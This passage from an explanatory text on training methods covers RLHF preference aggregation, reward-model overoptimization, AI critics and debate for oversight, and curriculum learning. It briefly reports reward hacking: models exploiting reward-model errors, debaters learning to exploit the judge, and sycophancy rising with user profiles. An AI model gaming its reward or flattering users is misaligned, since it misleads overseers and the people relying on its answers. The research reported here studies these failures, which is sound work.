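Suppose 60% of the clinic's patients like brief replies best, medium ones next and long ones least, while the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Every comparison then splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put brief 0.27 above medium and medium 0.27 above long. If the program starts with equal shares of each length and the penalty weight is 0.1, after training it writes brief replies 93% of the time, medium ones 6% and long ones less than 1%. It almost never writes the long replies that 40% of patients like best, and it rarely writes medium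 ones, although nobody ranks them last.

Some developers lose the minority view even earlier, before reward modelling. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a step in which developers combine several people's ratings of the same output. If they keep only the majority's choice, a 60-to-40 split looks the same as unanimous agreement.

Averaging, like repeated labelling, is useful when raters are all trying to find the same fact. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that single raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. A developer therefore needs to know whether raters disagree because some are mistaken or because they want different things. Many papers don't report enough to tell. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which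 found that most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between annotators.

Some raters may have no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often invent an answer on the spot, especially about values. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so it is risky to treat inconsistency as harmless noise. But removing these annotators is also a choice about whose views count, since some of them may have found the questions hard.

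Fitting answers to each user, so that patients who want long replies get them, is the obvious remedy but can make sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The clinic could reduce this risk by storing each patient's preferred reply length but not their opinions about antibiotics.

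### Over-optimizing the reward model

A reward model can predict human choices well on ordinary answers and still fail when used to train a model, because training searches for answers with unusually high scores. Some of these answers are excellent, but others score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller models. The gold model's scores for the language model's answers first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

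The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward, measured from its starting level, then follows

R = d(a − bd)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, b ln d replaces bd, and the true reward still rises and then falls. The next table uses made-up values, a = 1 and b = 0.2, and assumes that predicted reward grows in proportion to d.

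| Answers to choose from | d | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0.86 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the curve. If the model's scores equal the true reward plus noise with the same variance as that reward, an answer that scores two points above the mean is on average only one point better than the mean. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so some other kind of error must make the true reward fall, plausibly the reward model's unreliability on unfamiliar answers.

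Developers can stop before the peak, and in this experiment the KL penalty had much the same effect. They can also collect more comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for the achievable gain and tests it with up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of the KL divergence the developer allows, whichever is smaller. Taken literally, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by about 12%, and doubling the gain from its level at 10,000 would take 10¹⁶ comparisons.

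Other changes to the method offer limited help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of overoptimization curve in DPO and similar methods. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the models share some mistakes.

The third premise is therefore true up to a point, which developers have to find by testing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, among other checks, collecting fresh human judgements that are not used in training. These can expose a reward model's errors if people don't make the same ones, but they would not have exposed the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where fresh human approval rose while correctness stayed almost flat.

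### Helping the evaluators

When evaluators lack the time or knowledge to spot errors, another model can help them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code. It caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who took around 50 minutes per example. Compared with reviewers working alone, those who used the model wrote more thorough critiques but also reported more imaginary or trivial bugs. They reported fewer of these than the model did by itself.

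OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The first group included only answers the critic had flagged, so the comparison overstates how much critiques help reviewers spot problems. But the critic did find bad training data that people had missed.

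A critic's verdict can also mislead. Jain and colleagues had people and a model check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People's majority vote was right on 71.3% of those 280. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they could also see the model's search results and quotations from sources. This is complementary performance, in which people and a model together do better than either alone.

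Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict as well did not significantly improve their accuracy. It helped them when the model was right but misled them when the model was wrong. As the pool of raters gained practice, single raters' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

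Another approach is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected by chance with two answers. A single model arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Combining weighted votes from several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

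Better evaluation should produce a better trained model, but few studies have tested this. McAleese and colleagues did not test it because of the cost, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward) than ordinary AI feedback. In the other, debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. These methods may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in every game declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

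## What a curriculum is and why order might matter

Labels and feedback set the target of training. A curriculum leaves the target alone and changes when each example reaches the model.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, define a curriculum by three choices:

- The scoring function s(x) gives each example x a difficulty score.
- The pacing function g(t) sets how many of the sorted examples are available at step t.
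- The order is easiest first, hardest first (an anti-curriculum) or random.

The developer scores all N examples and sorts them in the chosen order. At each step t, the model trains on random batches from the first g(t) examples. The simplest pacing function grows in a straight line:

g(t) = N × [b + (1 − b) × t / (aT)] until t = aT, and g(t) = N after that

Here T is the total number of steps, b is the share of the data available at the start, and a is the share of the training time before all the data are available. With 1,000 messages, 100 steps, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the clinic's classifier starts with the 200 easiest messages, has 600 at step 40 and all 1,000 from step 80. The developer computes the scores before training begins, so this kind of curriculum can't adjust to what the model has learned.

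### What only looks like a curriculum

An older definition, from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, uses weights instead of a sorted list. At step t the model draws example z with probability

Q_t(z) ∝ W_t(z) P(z)

where P is the data the model should finally learn from and W_t(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. No example's weight may fall, the variety of the data must rise, and every weight must reach 1 by the end.

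This definition rules out two common practices. Dropping bad data leaves some weights at 0 permanently. Changing the mix of sources, for example from web pages to textbooks late in training, lowers the weight of the web pages and may not involve scoring anything for difficulty. Usage varies, though, and *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) also gives a broader definition under which any planned change in the weights counts as a curriculum.

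A training set that grows in random order is harder to tell apart from a curriculum, because it has the same pacing function and lacks only the difficulty scores. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) used one as a control when training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 89.2%, the growing random set 84.4%, easy-first order 86.1% and hard-first order 79.9%. In this run, the pacing lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and easy-first order recovered 1.7 of them, which left it about three points below ordinary training. With a second network, VGG-16, easy-first order gave no gain over random order.

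In the same experiment, each model trained on 10,000 images in the first stage. The model trained on the easiest fifth of the data then had 69.8% accuracy, and the model trained on a random fifth had 61.1%. Neither had started a second stage, so this gap comes from which images were selected, not from their order.

### Starting small

The argument for easy-to-hard order owes much to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to remember across the relative clause that "boys" is plural.

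When Elman used the full language from the start, the network failed even on its own training sentences. He then divided training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from none to a quarter, a half, three-quarters and finally all. This time the network succeeded, and it could handle new sentences too. It also succeeded on the full language when he began by erasing its memory every three or four words and lengthened the span in stages. (Under the strict definition Elman's phases are not a curriculum, because the simple sentences lose weight.)

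Elman's explanation is that gradient training changes the parameters in small steps from their current values. Simple sentences first teach the network about nouns, verbs and number, which keeps the parameters in a good region during later training. But he pointed out that the same property can trap a network. The exclusive-or function gives 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If training leaves out the case of two 1s until late, the network typically learns "or" and can't recover. Starting small therefore helps only if what the network learns from the early examples also holds for the later ones.

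In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) could not reproduce the benefit. They ran 240 trials with similar networks on six types of artificial language. Half the trials began with simple sentences, and the other half used 75% complex sentences throughout. Starting with complex sentences gave better results overall, and starting with simple ones did not do better on any of the six types.

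They then matched one language to Elman's and used training settings similar to his. Training on the full language from the start still gave a lower error than starting with simple sentences (0.088 against 0.107), but both errors were more than twenty times the 0.0042 they had got with their own settings. Elman's settings may therefore explain why his network failed on the full language, but not why it succeeded when training was staged.

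Rohde and Plaut found one exception. In a language where every sentence was complex and the relative clause had no connection with the main clause, starting simple cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Real sentences are rarely like this, since the words between a noun and its verb usually contain clues to the verb. Rohde and Plaut argue that networks learn short-range patterns first without help and then build on them. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they reported that starting small became a hindrance as they made the languages more like English. Elman showed that order can matter a great deal, but his result only weakly supports easy-first order as a general rule.

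### A smoother path to a good minimum

Bengio and colleagues offered a more general argument, based on continuation methods. The loss of a neural network can have many local minima, where every small step increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. A continuation method first minimizes a smoothed version of the loss, then gradually restores the detail while keeping the parameters at a minimum of the loss.

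Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is θ² + 10 sin²θ, which has its minimum of 0 at θ = 0. Gradient descent with small steps from θ = 3 stops at about 2.84, where the loss is still about 9. If the developer first minimizes θ² alone, which brings θ to 0, and then gradually adds the sine term, θ stays at 0.

The argument assumes, without any guarantee, that a loss computed on easy examples works like the smoothed loss. This assumption can fail, as in Elman's exclusive-or case, where the first three patterns lead the network to a minimum that is wrong for the full set of four. *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) showed that under mild conditions an ideal curriculum does not move the global minimum. Training may still not reach that minimum.

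Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on images of shapes. The easy set contained squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the target set contained rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all kinds. Over 20 random starts, a network with three hidden layers did best when it spent the first half of the 256 training rounds on the easy set. Because the curriculum had given it extra examples, the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start, and that network's error was significantly higher. This is good evidence that order mattered on this task, but it doesn't establish that the curriculum worked by helping the network escape local minima.

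In their second test, a language model began with the 5,000 most frequent words of Wikipedia and gained another 5,000 on each pass, up to 20,000. The researchers measured the logarithm of the correct word's rank among the model's predictions, where lower is better. The model scored 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 with ordinary training, a statistically significant but small difference.

The continuation argument does not apply to the clinic's original classifier. The classifier's loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minima apart from the best one, so any well-run training reaches the same solution.

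### Cleaner examples

Easy examples may also help because they contain fewer mistakes. Bengio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 50 points drawn from two overlapping classes. Its error on new data was 16.3% when they used only points on the correct side of the best possible boundary, compared with 17.1% without that restriction.

This supports cleaning the data more than ordering it. The classifier never saw the noisy points, whereas a curriculum in the strict sense eventually includes all of them. The researchers could identify the noisy points only because they had generated the data and knew the true boundary. If easy examples are valuable because they are clean, a developer could just as well use them last, to correct errors the classifier learned from the noisy ones.

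### When order matters in theory

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, worked out which order of examples works best in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The "teacher" is a fixed rule that labels the data, and the "student" is a one-layer network that learns from those labels. In the main case, half of the input features are relevant to the label and half are irrelevant. An example's difficulty is Δ, the variance of its irrelevant features. In easy examples Δ = 0, so those features are all zero.

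The student's accuracy on examples of difficulty Δ is

½ + (1/π) arcsin[R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i))]

R measures how well the student's relevant weights match the teacher's, T is the size of the teacher's weights, and Q_r and Q_i are the sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights. Suppose the relevant weights are perfect, so that R, T and Q_r all equal 1, but Q_i is also 1. The student then gets every easy example right but only 75% of examples with Δ = 1. Cutting Q_i to 0.25 raises accuracy on the Δ = 1 examples to 85%.

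Easy examples help because a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. When the irrelevant features are zero, the step can improve the relevant weights without changing the others. Whether this early advantage lasts depends on the rest of the training.

| Conditions | Best order | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The student sees each example once, with well-chosen settings | Usually easy first | The relevant weights improve before the noise arrives. |
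| The same, but with little data and few easy examples | Hard first | The student may use clean data better after the noise has passed. |
| The student sees each example once but starts with large weights | Hard first | The easy phase extracts too little before the hard phase begins. |
| The student trains on each phase's data until it converges | No difference from order alone | The loss is convex, so the last phase decides the result. |
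| All features are relevant | No benefit from easy first | The student has no noise to learn to ignore. |

Even in the first row, easy-first order mostly speeds up learning and adds little to final accuracy. The second and third rows may explain why some researchers have recommended hard-first order. Saglietti and colleagues, however, regard its success with large starting weights as a sign of poor settings.

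Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the weights learned in the previous phase, so that order would matter even when the student trains to convergence. Easy-first order then nearly always performed best and hard-first second, with both ahead of ordinary training. So a developer who wants a lasting benefit from a curriculum may need to change the loss as well as the order.

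The last row of the table agrees with research on people. Saglietti and colleagues cite experiments by Pashler and Mozer in which participants learned to classify cartoon creatures. Starting with exaggerated examples gave no benefit when the creatures varied only in the relevant feature, but a strong benefit when 75% of the features were irrelevant. The row also fits how people taught the robot about graspable objects. They started with extreme cases, and the objects have many irrelevant features.

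A one-layer student has no bad local minima, so this theory can't test the continuation argument. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer network on a noisy version of exclusive-or, where training can get stuck in a bad minimum. Easy-first order helped most at intermediate noise. With little noise, it sometimes led the network into the nearest bad minimum, and with a lot of noise no order helped. The benefit also vanished when the network had many more hidden units than the task required. A large network probably contains some units that start near a good solution, so it needs a curriculum less.

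### Letting the model decide what is easy

Self-paced learning replaces the fixed difficulty score with the model's current loss. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, choose the parameters w and a switch vᵢ for each example, where 1 includes the example and 0 leaves it out, to minimize

r(w) + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − (1/K) Σ vᵢ

Here fᵢ is the loss on example i and r(w) is a penalty that discourages extreme parameters. Including an example adds its loss but subtracts 1/K, so for given parameters it is best to include only the examples whose loss is below 1/K. The algorithm alternates between setting the switches and retraining, and it lowers K over time to raise this threshold.

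Suppose four messages have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0.

| Loss | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | In | In |
| 0.5 | In | In |
| 0.9 | Out | In |
| 2.0 | Out | Out |

Kumar and colleagues raised the threshold by a factor of 1.3 per round. Starting from 0.6, the third message would enter after two rounds and the fourth after five if the losses stayed the same, though retraining changes them. In one of their tests, on classifying DNA sequences for five proteins, self-paced learning changed the error by at most 0.6 percentage points for four proteins. For the fifth, it cut the error from 35.4% to 30.8%, because the standard method had got stuck in a bad local minimum.

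The fourth message may be from a patient who described a heart attack in mild words, and the nurse correctly marked it as urgent. Or it may be a routine renewal that she marked as urgent by mistake. If the classifier gives each a 13.5% probability of being urgent, both have a loss of −ln 0.135, or 2.0. The rule uses only the loss, so it can't protect the model from the mislabeled renewal without also excluding the heart attack message, which is the most useful example for training.

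When the threshold is fixed and the switches are set optimally, each example adds the smaller of its loss and 1/K, minus a constant, to the objective. Slightly reducing a loss that is above the threshold therefore does not lower the objective. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) proved that self-paced learning in effect minimizes a hidden objective of this general kind. The cap on each example's loss explains the method's robustness to bad data, but it also makes the method insensitive to rare cases until the threshold rises.

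Kommalage and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a score that uses more of a model's output. They multiply the total probability the model gives to classes other than the label by a measure of how unevenly that probability is spread among them. They say this filters out mislabelled images, but their formula can do the opposite. If someone labels a clear photograph of a dog as a cat, a good model puts nearly all its probability on "dog", and the image gets almost the highest possible difficulty score. An unrecognizable image for which the model gives all ten classes equal probability scores zero and counts as easy. Somebody has to look at the example to tell an error from a rare case.

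### Where people enter, and what they may get wrong

In the classic form of curriculum learning, people decide which examples are hard and how quickly to introduce them. Elman knew which sentences had relative clauses, and Bengio and colleagues knew that squares vary less than rectangles. A developer without such knowledge could treat people's slow answers as a sign of difficulty, although an answer may be slow only because the message was long.

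Other methods move most of this work to a model.

| Method | What determines difficulty | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined curriculum | Knowledge of the task, or people's response times | A schedule that a person writes |
| Self-paced learning | The model's own current loss | A threshold that rises on a person's schedule |
| Transfer teacher | The confidence or loss of another trained model | Usually a schedule that a person writes |
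| Reinforcement-learning teacher | A second model that chooses data using feedback from the first | The same second model |

*Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018) recommends a transfer teacher when people's difficulty scores are unreliable or too expensive, provided the teacher is good enough. A reinforcement-learning teacher can adapt throughout training, but *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) notes that training this teacher sometimes takes longer than training the original model.

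A person who controls only the schedule decides how soon the difficult examples arrive, but not which examples are difficult. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* describes a trade-off in which a predefined curriculum ignores feedback about the learner, while self-paced learning can't use prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge can also mislead, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a model. Kumar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the features the algorithm uses and the solutions it can represent. The clinic's nurse would instantly recognize "my left arm has gone heavy and I'm sweating" as urgent. If the technician's word list contains none of those words, the message gets a count of zero, the same as a prescription renewal. A rambling message that names five symptoms may take the nurse a minute to judge but is easy for the classifier.

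How difficult an example is also depends on the model learning it. Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learn images in a similar order, but that the order differs more between convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and fully connected ones. A difficulty score that suits one model may therefore not suit its replacement.

A developer can check difficulty scores before building a curriculum on them. Kommalage and colleagues divided test images into five groups by their teacher's scores, then measured the accuracy of a model trained without a curriculum. With a teacher trained on all the data, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. With a teacher trained on a tenth of the data, accuracy was almost the same in every group, so those scores were a poor guide to which images the model would misclassify. The clinic could test the nurse's ratings the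 same way.

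## Whether curricula improve training, and who should design them

A difficulty score can correctly predict a model's mistakes and still be useless for ordering its training. In 2020, Wu and colleagues trained over 25,000 image classifiers on four data sets to test whether sorting training examples by difficulty helps. For the main experiment, they combined three orders (easiest first, hardest first and random) with 180 pacing functions, making 540 strategies. They ran each strategy three times on each of two standard collections of small photographs.

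### Why the random order matters

A classifier that starts with a few easy examples may improve because it sees a small set many times, rather than because the examples are easy. As in the ResNet-18 experiment, a random order tests for this, because the training set grows at the same rate but isn't sorted by difficulty. Wu and colleagues ran this test with every pacing function.

Anyone who tries hundreds of strategies and reports the best will probably find one that beats the average ordinary run by chance. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues made 540 ordinary runs, averaged them in 180 groups of three, and compared the best curriculum with the best of these groups as well as with the overall average.

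With clean labels and the full training time, no order gave a statistically significant improvement. Random order did at least as well as easiest-first and hardest-first, so any small benefit came from the growing data set and not from sorting by difficulty. One likely reason is that networks already learn easy examples first. Wu and colleagues recorded the point after which a network always classified each image correctly. Networks learned the images in much the same order in easiest-first training as in ordinary training, and only hardest-first training clearly changed that order.

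Easiest-first order did help when training was short. The full runs took 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. At 1,760 steps (five passes) and 352 steps (one pass), easiest-first training beat ordinary training and both other orders. It also helped when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some images, which fits the idea that easy examples tend to have cleaner labels. Hardest-first order did not help in either case.

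### Sorting text for language models

Language models usually go through their pretraining text only once, so pretraining is more like Wu and colleagues' shortest runs than their longest. This makes it a promising place for a curriculum, and many researchers have tried one. In the BabyLM challenge, first held in 2023, teams trained language models on no more than 100 million words, because children hear fewer than that by the age of 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report that 13 teams (42%) tried some form of curriculum, making it the most popular approach. These teams sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly another model predicted them, and some sorted whole sources.

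Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, and the highest scores went to teams that had changed the model's architecture. The entries differed in many other ways, so the contest can't isolate the effect of order. But one team compared a range of curricula under controlled conditions and found no widespread improvement either. Another entry, which ordered whole sources, won its track, though it had also recombined the text into many new training samples.

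The teams may have sorted by the wrong kind of difficulty. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) took its scores from a model rather than from human ideas about what is hard. The researchers trained a model on BabyLM text in random order, then calculated how closely each document's gradient matched the average gradient across all documents. A high score, which they call high influence, indicates a typical document, and a low score indicates an outlier. They built ten training plans from these scores, added four baselines, and trained 84 small models.

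Some plans raised average benchmark accuracy by more than ten percentage points over random order, but the evidence that order caused the gains is weak. Sorting from low to high influence did not consistently beat sorting from high to low. The largest gain, 12.4 points, came from a plan that dropped the least influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffled the rest, which is data selection rather than ordering. The RoBERTa models gained most, but they also had the most room to improve. When trained in random order, they scored 46.6% on that data set, compared with 54.1% for the Llama-type models, whose largest gain on any data set was 4.6 points. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may help by putting similar documents in the same batch. They trained only one model for each combination of architecture, data and plan, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

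Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues provide better evidence in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) that order itself can help. They trained over 200 models, most of them with 0.5 billion parameters, on text they had scored in six ways, including by variety of vocabulary, document length and how well the text compresses. With the best combinations of score and schedule, a model matched the best benchmark average of ordinary training in 18% to 45% fewer steps, though the 45% figure is for getting within half a percent of that average. When the team followed the sorted phase with 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of new text in random order, the models stayed up to 3.5% ahead.

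Other combinations had no effect or made results worse. Models that started with the least surprising text learned quickly at first but got worse later, probably because the most surprising text contained a lot of junk.

A model that peaks early in an easiest-first run has not yet been trained on much difficult text, so the gain could come from leaving that text out. To check, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the text from before the peak and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than the ordinary baseline but worse than the model trained on the same text in order. Leaving out difficult text therefore explains part of the gain, and order seems to explain the rest.

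The benefit may not last as models grow. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They trained every model on the same text, either in random order or sorted by one of three measures: the age at which people usually learn the words, the frequency of the words, or the variety of the verbs. With random order, the smallest models had noisier gradients, and the loss of small models began to rise late in training. Sorting reduced both problems. The differences between orders were much smaller at 410 million parameters, and a comparison of two orders at 1 billion fitted the same trend.

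The curricula improved some skills and worsened others. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about nine points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points.

Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb order for one small model, which removed much of that order's advantage, so direction matters. But sorting by any of these scores also changes when each kind of source appears in training. The frequency order, for example, put a lot of programming code near the beginning and general web text near the end. A model could benefit from seeing code early even if difficulty had nothing to do with it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

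### How the learning rate can reverse the result

Order also determines how large a gradient step each example gets. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, as training goes on. A late example moves the parameters less than an early one, but the model has less time to forget it.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) examines this trade-off in mid-training, the late phase of pretraining that uses smaller, more valuable data sets. The researchers made over 250 training runs. In the main experiments, they pretrained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text and the rest more web text. They wanted the lowest possible loss on mathematics. Because the amount of mathematical text and the length of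 training were fixed, they could change only the timing of the mathematical text.

The simplest plan is to save all the mathematics for a final stage with no other data, but the final stage can also start earlier and mix the mathematics with web text. If mathematics makes up a share α of the whole phase and a share γ of the final stage, the final stage must fill α/γ of the phase. With α = 10%, the final stage takes up the last 10% of the phase if it is all mathematics, or the last 20% if it is half web text.

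When the learning rate fell steadily through the whole phase, mixing gave a lower loss on mathematics than the pure final stage. When the researchers kept the learning rate constant and changed nothing else, the pure final stage gave the lower loss. The same reversal appeared with all three amounts of mathematics, and in a larger model of a different design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

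Some simple arithmetic helps explain the result. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero and α is 10%.

| Mathematics in the final stage | When the stage runs | Average step size for mathematics, falling rate | Average step size for mathematics, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Last 10% | 5% of the peak | 100% of the peak |
| 50% | Last 20% | 10% of the peak | 100% of the peak |
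| 25% | Last 40% | 20% of the peak | 100% of the peak |

With a falling learning rate, the training steps on mathematical text are four times as large in the 25% mixture as in the pure stage. With a constant rate, introducing that text early doesn't make the steps larger, and it gives the model more time to forget what it learned. The paper also analyses a simplified mathematical model of training, in which saving all the mathematical text for the end is best under a constant rate but may not be if the rate falls steeply enough. For long training under such a falling rate, and with some further assumptions, the best plan starts with web text, then uses a mixture, and ends with pure mathematics.

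Changing both schedules together worked better still. The researchers kept the learning rate at its peak when they introduced the mathematics and lowered it only near the end of training. They tried different lengths for this final decline in 19 sets of runs. In every set, the best decline took up between 10% and 40% of the training time left after the mathematics was introduced, and it beat both a constant rate and a rate that began to fall immediately.

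Bergsma, Dey and Hestness found that the best place for valuable data in training depends on the learning-rate schedule (*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, 2025). They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a blend rich in programming code. For each schedule they trained ten models, placing this blend in a different tenth of training each time. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the blend helped most before the drop, but when the rate fell steadily to zero, it helped most in the last tenth.

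Bergsma and colleagues could predict when in training to add valuable data by testing a finished model on the batches it was trained on. New valuable data helped most at the point in training where the finished model's loss on those batches was lowest. They could estimate before training how this loss would vary across the batches, using the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that carries out the gradient steps, so a developer doesn't have to train a large model twice.

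These results make simple claims about order hard to interpret. If easiest-first order does worse than random order under a falling learning rate, the order may be bad, or the difficult examples may have arrived when the steps were too small for the model to learn much from them. Zhang and colleagues used a constant rate, so their gains might shrink under a falling one. Elgaar and Amiri held the learning-rate settings fixed across orders, which controls for those settings but may favour whichever order suits them. A fairer test would tune the learning-rate schedule for each order before comparing them.

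### Reasoning problems in post-training

Problems built from smaller steps ought to suit a curriculum, since a model could master the steps before combining them. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (March 2026), using artificial problems whose difficulty they knew exactly. They measured difficulty by the number of inference steps in a set of arithmetic problems, and by the number of characters in a set of logic puzzles where each character either always lies or always tells the truth.

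The team trained six open models, with between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, either on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Every schedule had the same number of updates, and the test included problems harder than any in training. No easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or mixed schedule consistently outperformed random sampling. For example, on arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, the smaller Llama model was 3% accurate before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 27% with random sampling and 28% with an easy-to-hard schedule.

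Training made a large difference in this study, but changing its order had almost no effect. Mordig and colleagues add that a curriculum might still speed up learning without changing the final result, and that much larger models might respond differently.

Training in separate stages can even do harm. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 107 million parameters, on 220,000 reasoning tasks about events and family relationships. An even mixture of difficulties gave better overall performance than a three-stage easy-to-hard schedule, which beat a six-stage one, although the staged schedules helped with harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues think that each new stage makes the model forget some of what it learned and uses some of the training to adjust to the new tasks. However, their stages removed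 the earlier tasks. A curriculum in the strict sense keeps the easy examples available, so it should cause less forgetting.

### When success is rare

A curriculum is more likely to help when rewards are sparse, meaning that the learner gets a reward only if it completes the task, which it rarely does. In supervised training, even a difficult example comes with the right answer, so the model can learn from it. But a learner that never earns a reward gets no indication of what to do differently. An easier version of the task can give it some early successes to learn from.

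The effect is easy to calculate for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares the reward for each with the average of the group. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers include both right and wrong ones is

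1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that eight answers are mixed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

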